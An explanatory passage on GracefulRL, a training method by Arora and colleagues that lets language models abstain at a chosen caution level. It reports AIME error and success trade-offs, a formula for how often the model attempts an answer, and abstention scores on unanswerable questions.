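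The largest effect was on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the fallback was to answer "I don't know". One model was trained to respond to five levels of caution, each selected by a sentence added to the prompt. At the most cautious level (c = 0.8), the error rate was 8.9%, compared with 79.1% at the level that rewarded only success. The success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower. Since at most 20.9% of answers were right at the level that rewarded only success, this was a loss of at least about 15% of the successes.

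These figures also show that GracefulRL doesn't maximise the reward it starts from. At the cautious setting, the average reward on AIME was at most 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.733, or about 0.76, whereas a model that always answered "I don't know" would have averaged 0.8.

The logarithms explain the difference. Suppose that attempts at some task succeed with a fixed probability p, and that the model makes an attempt with probability a and otherwise falls back. The objective is then highest at

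a = (1 − c) / (1 − p),

or at a = 1 if this is greater than 1. When p is at least c, the model should always try, which agrees with the earlier threshold for q = 0. When p is below c, the threshold calls for stopping, but GracefulRL still favours some attempts. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the model would try 22% of the time and make an error 20% of the time. This keeps it practising during training, but it could be dangerous in a deployed agent whose errors are irreversible. Such an agent would need a larger c or a separate check on risky actions. If p is exactly 0, no attempt ever succeeds, so only the second term affects the training and the model learns to fall back every time.

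The caution carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark of unanswerable questions from fields such as history and medicine, the model's score for abstaining at the right times rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. An ordinary chat model of similar size scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues have not yet tested the method on coding agents or long tasks, and they note that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify and may differ widely between domains.
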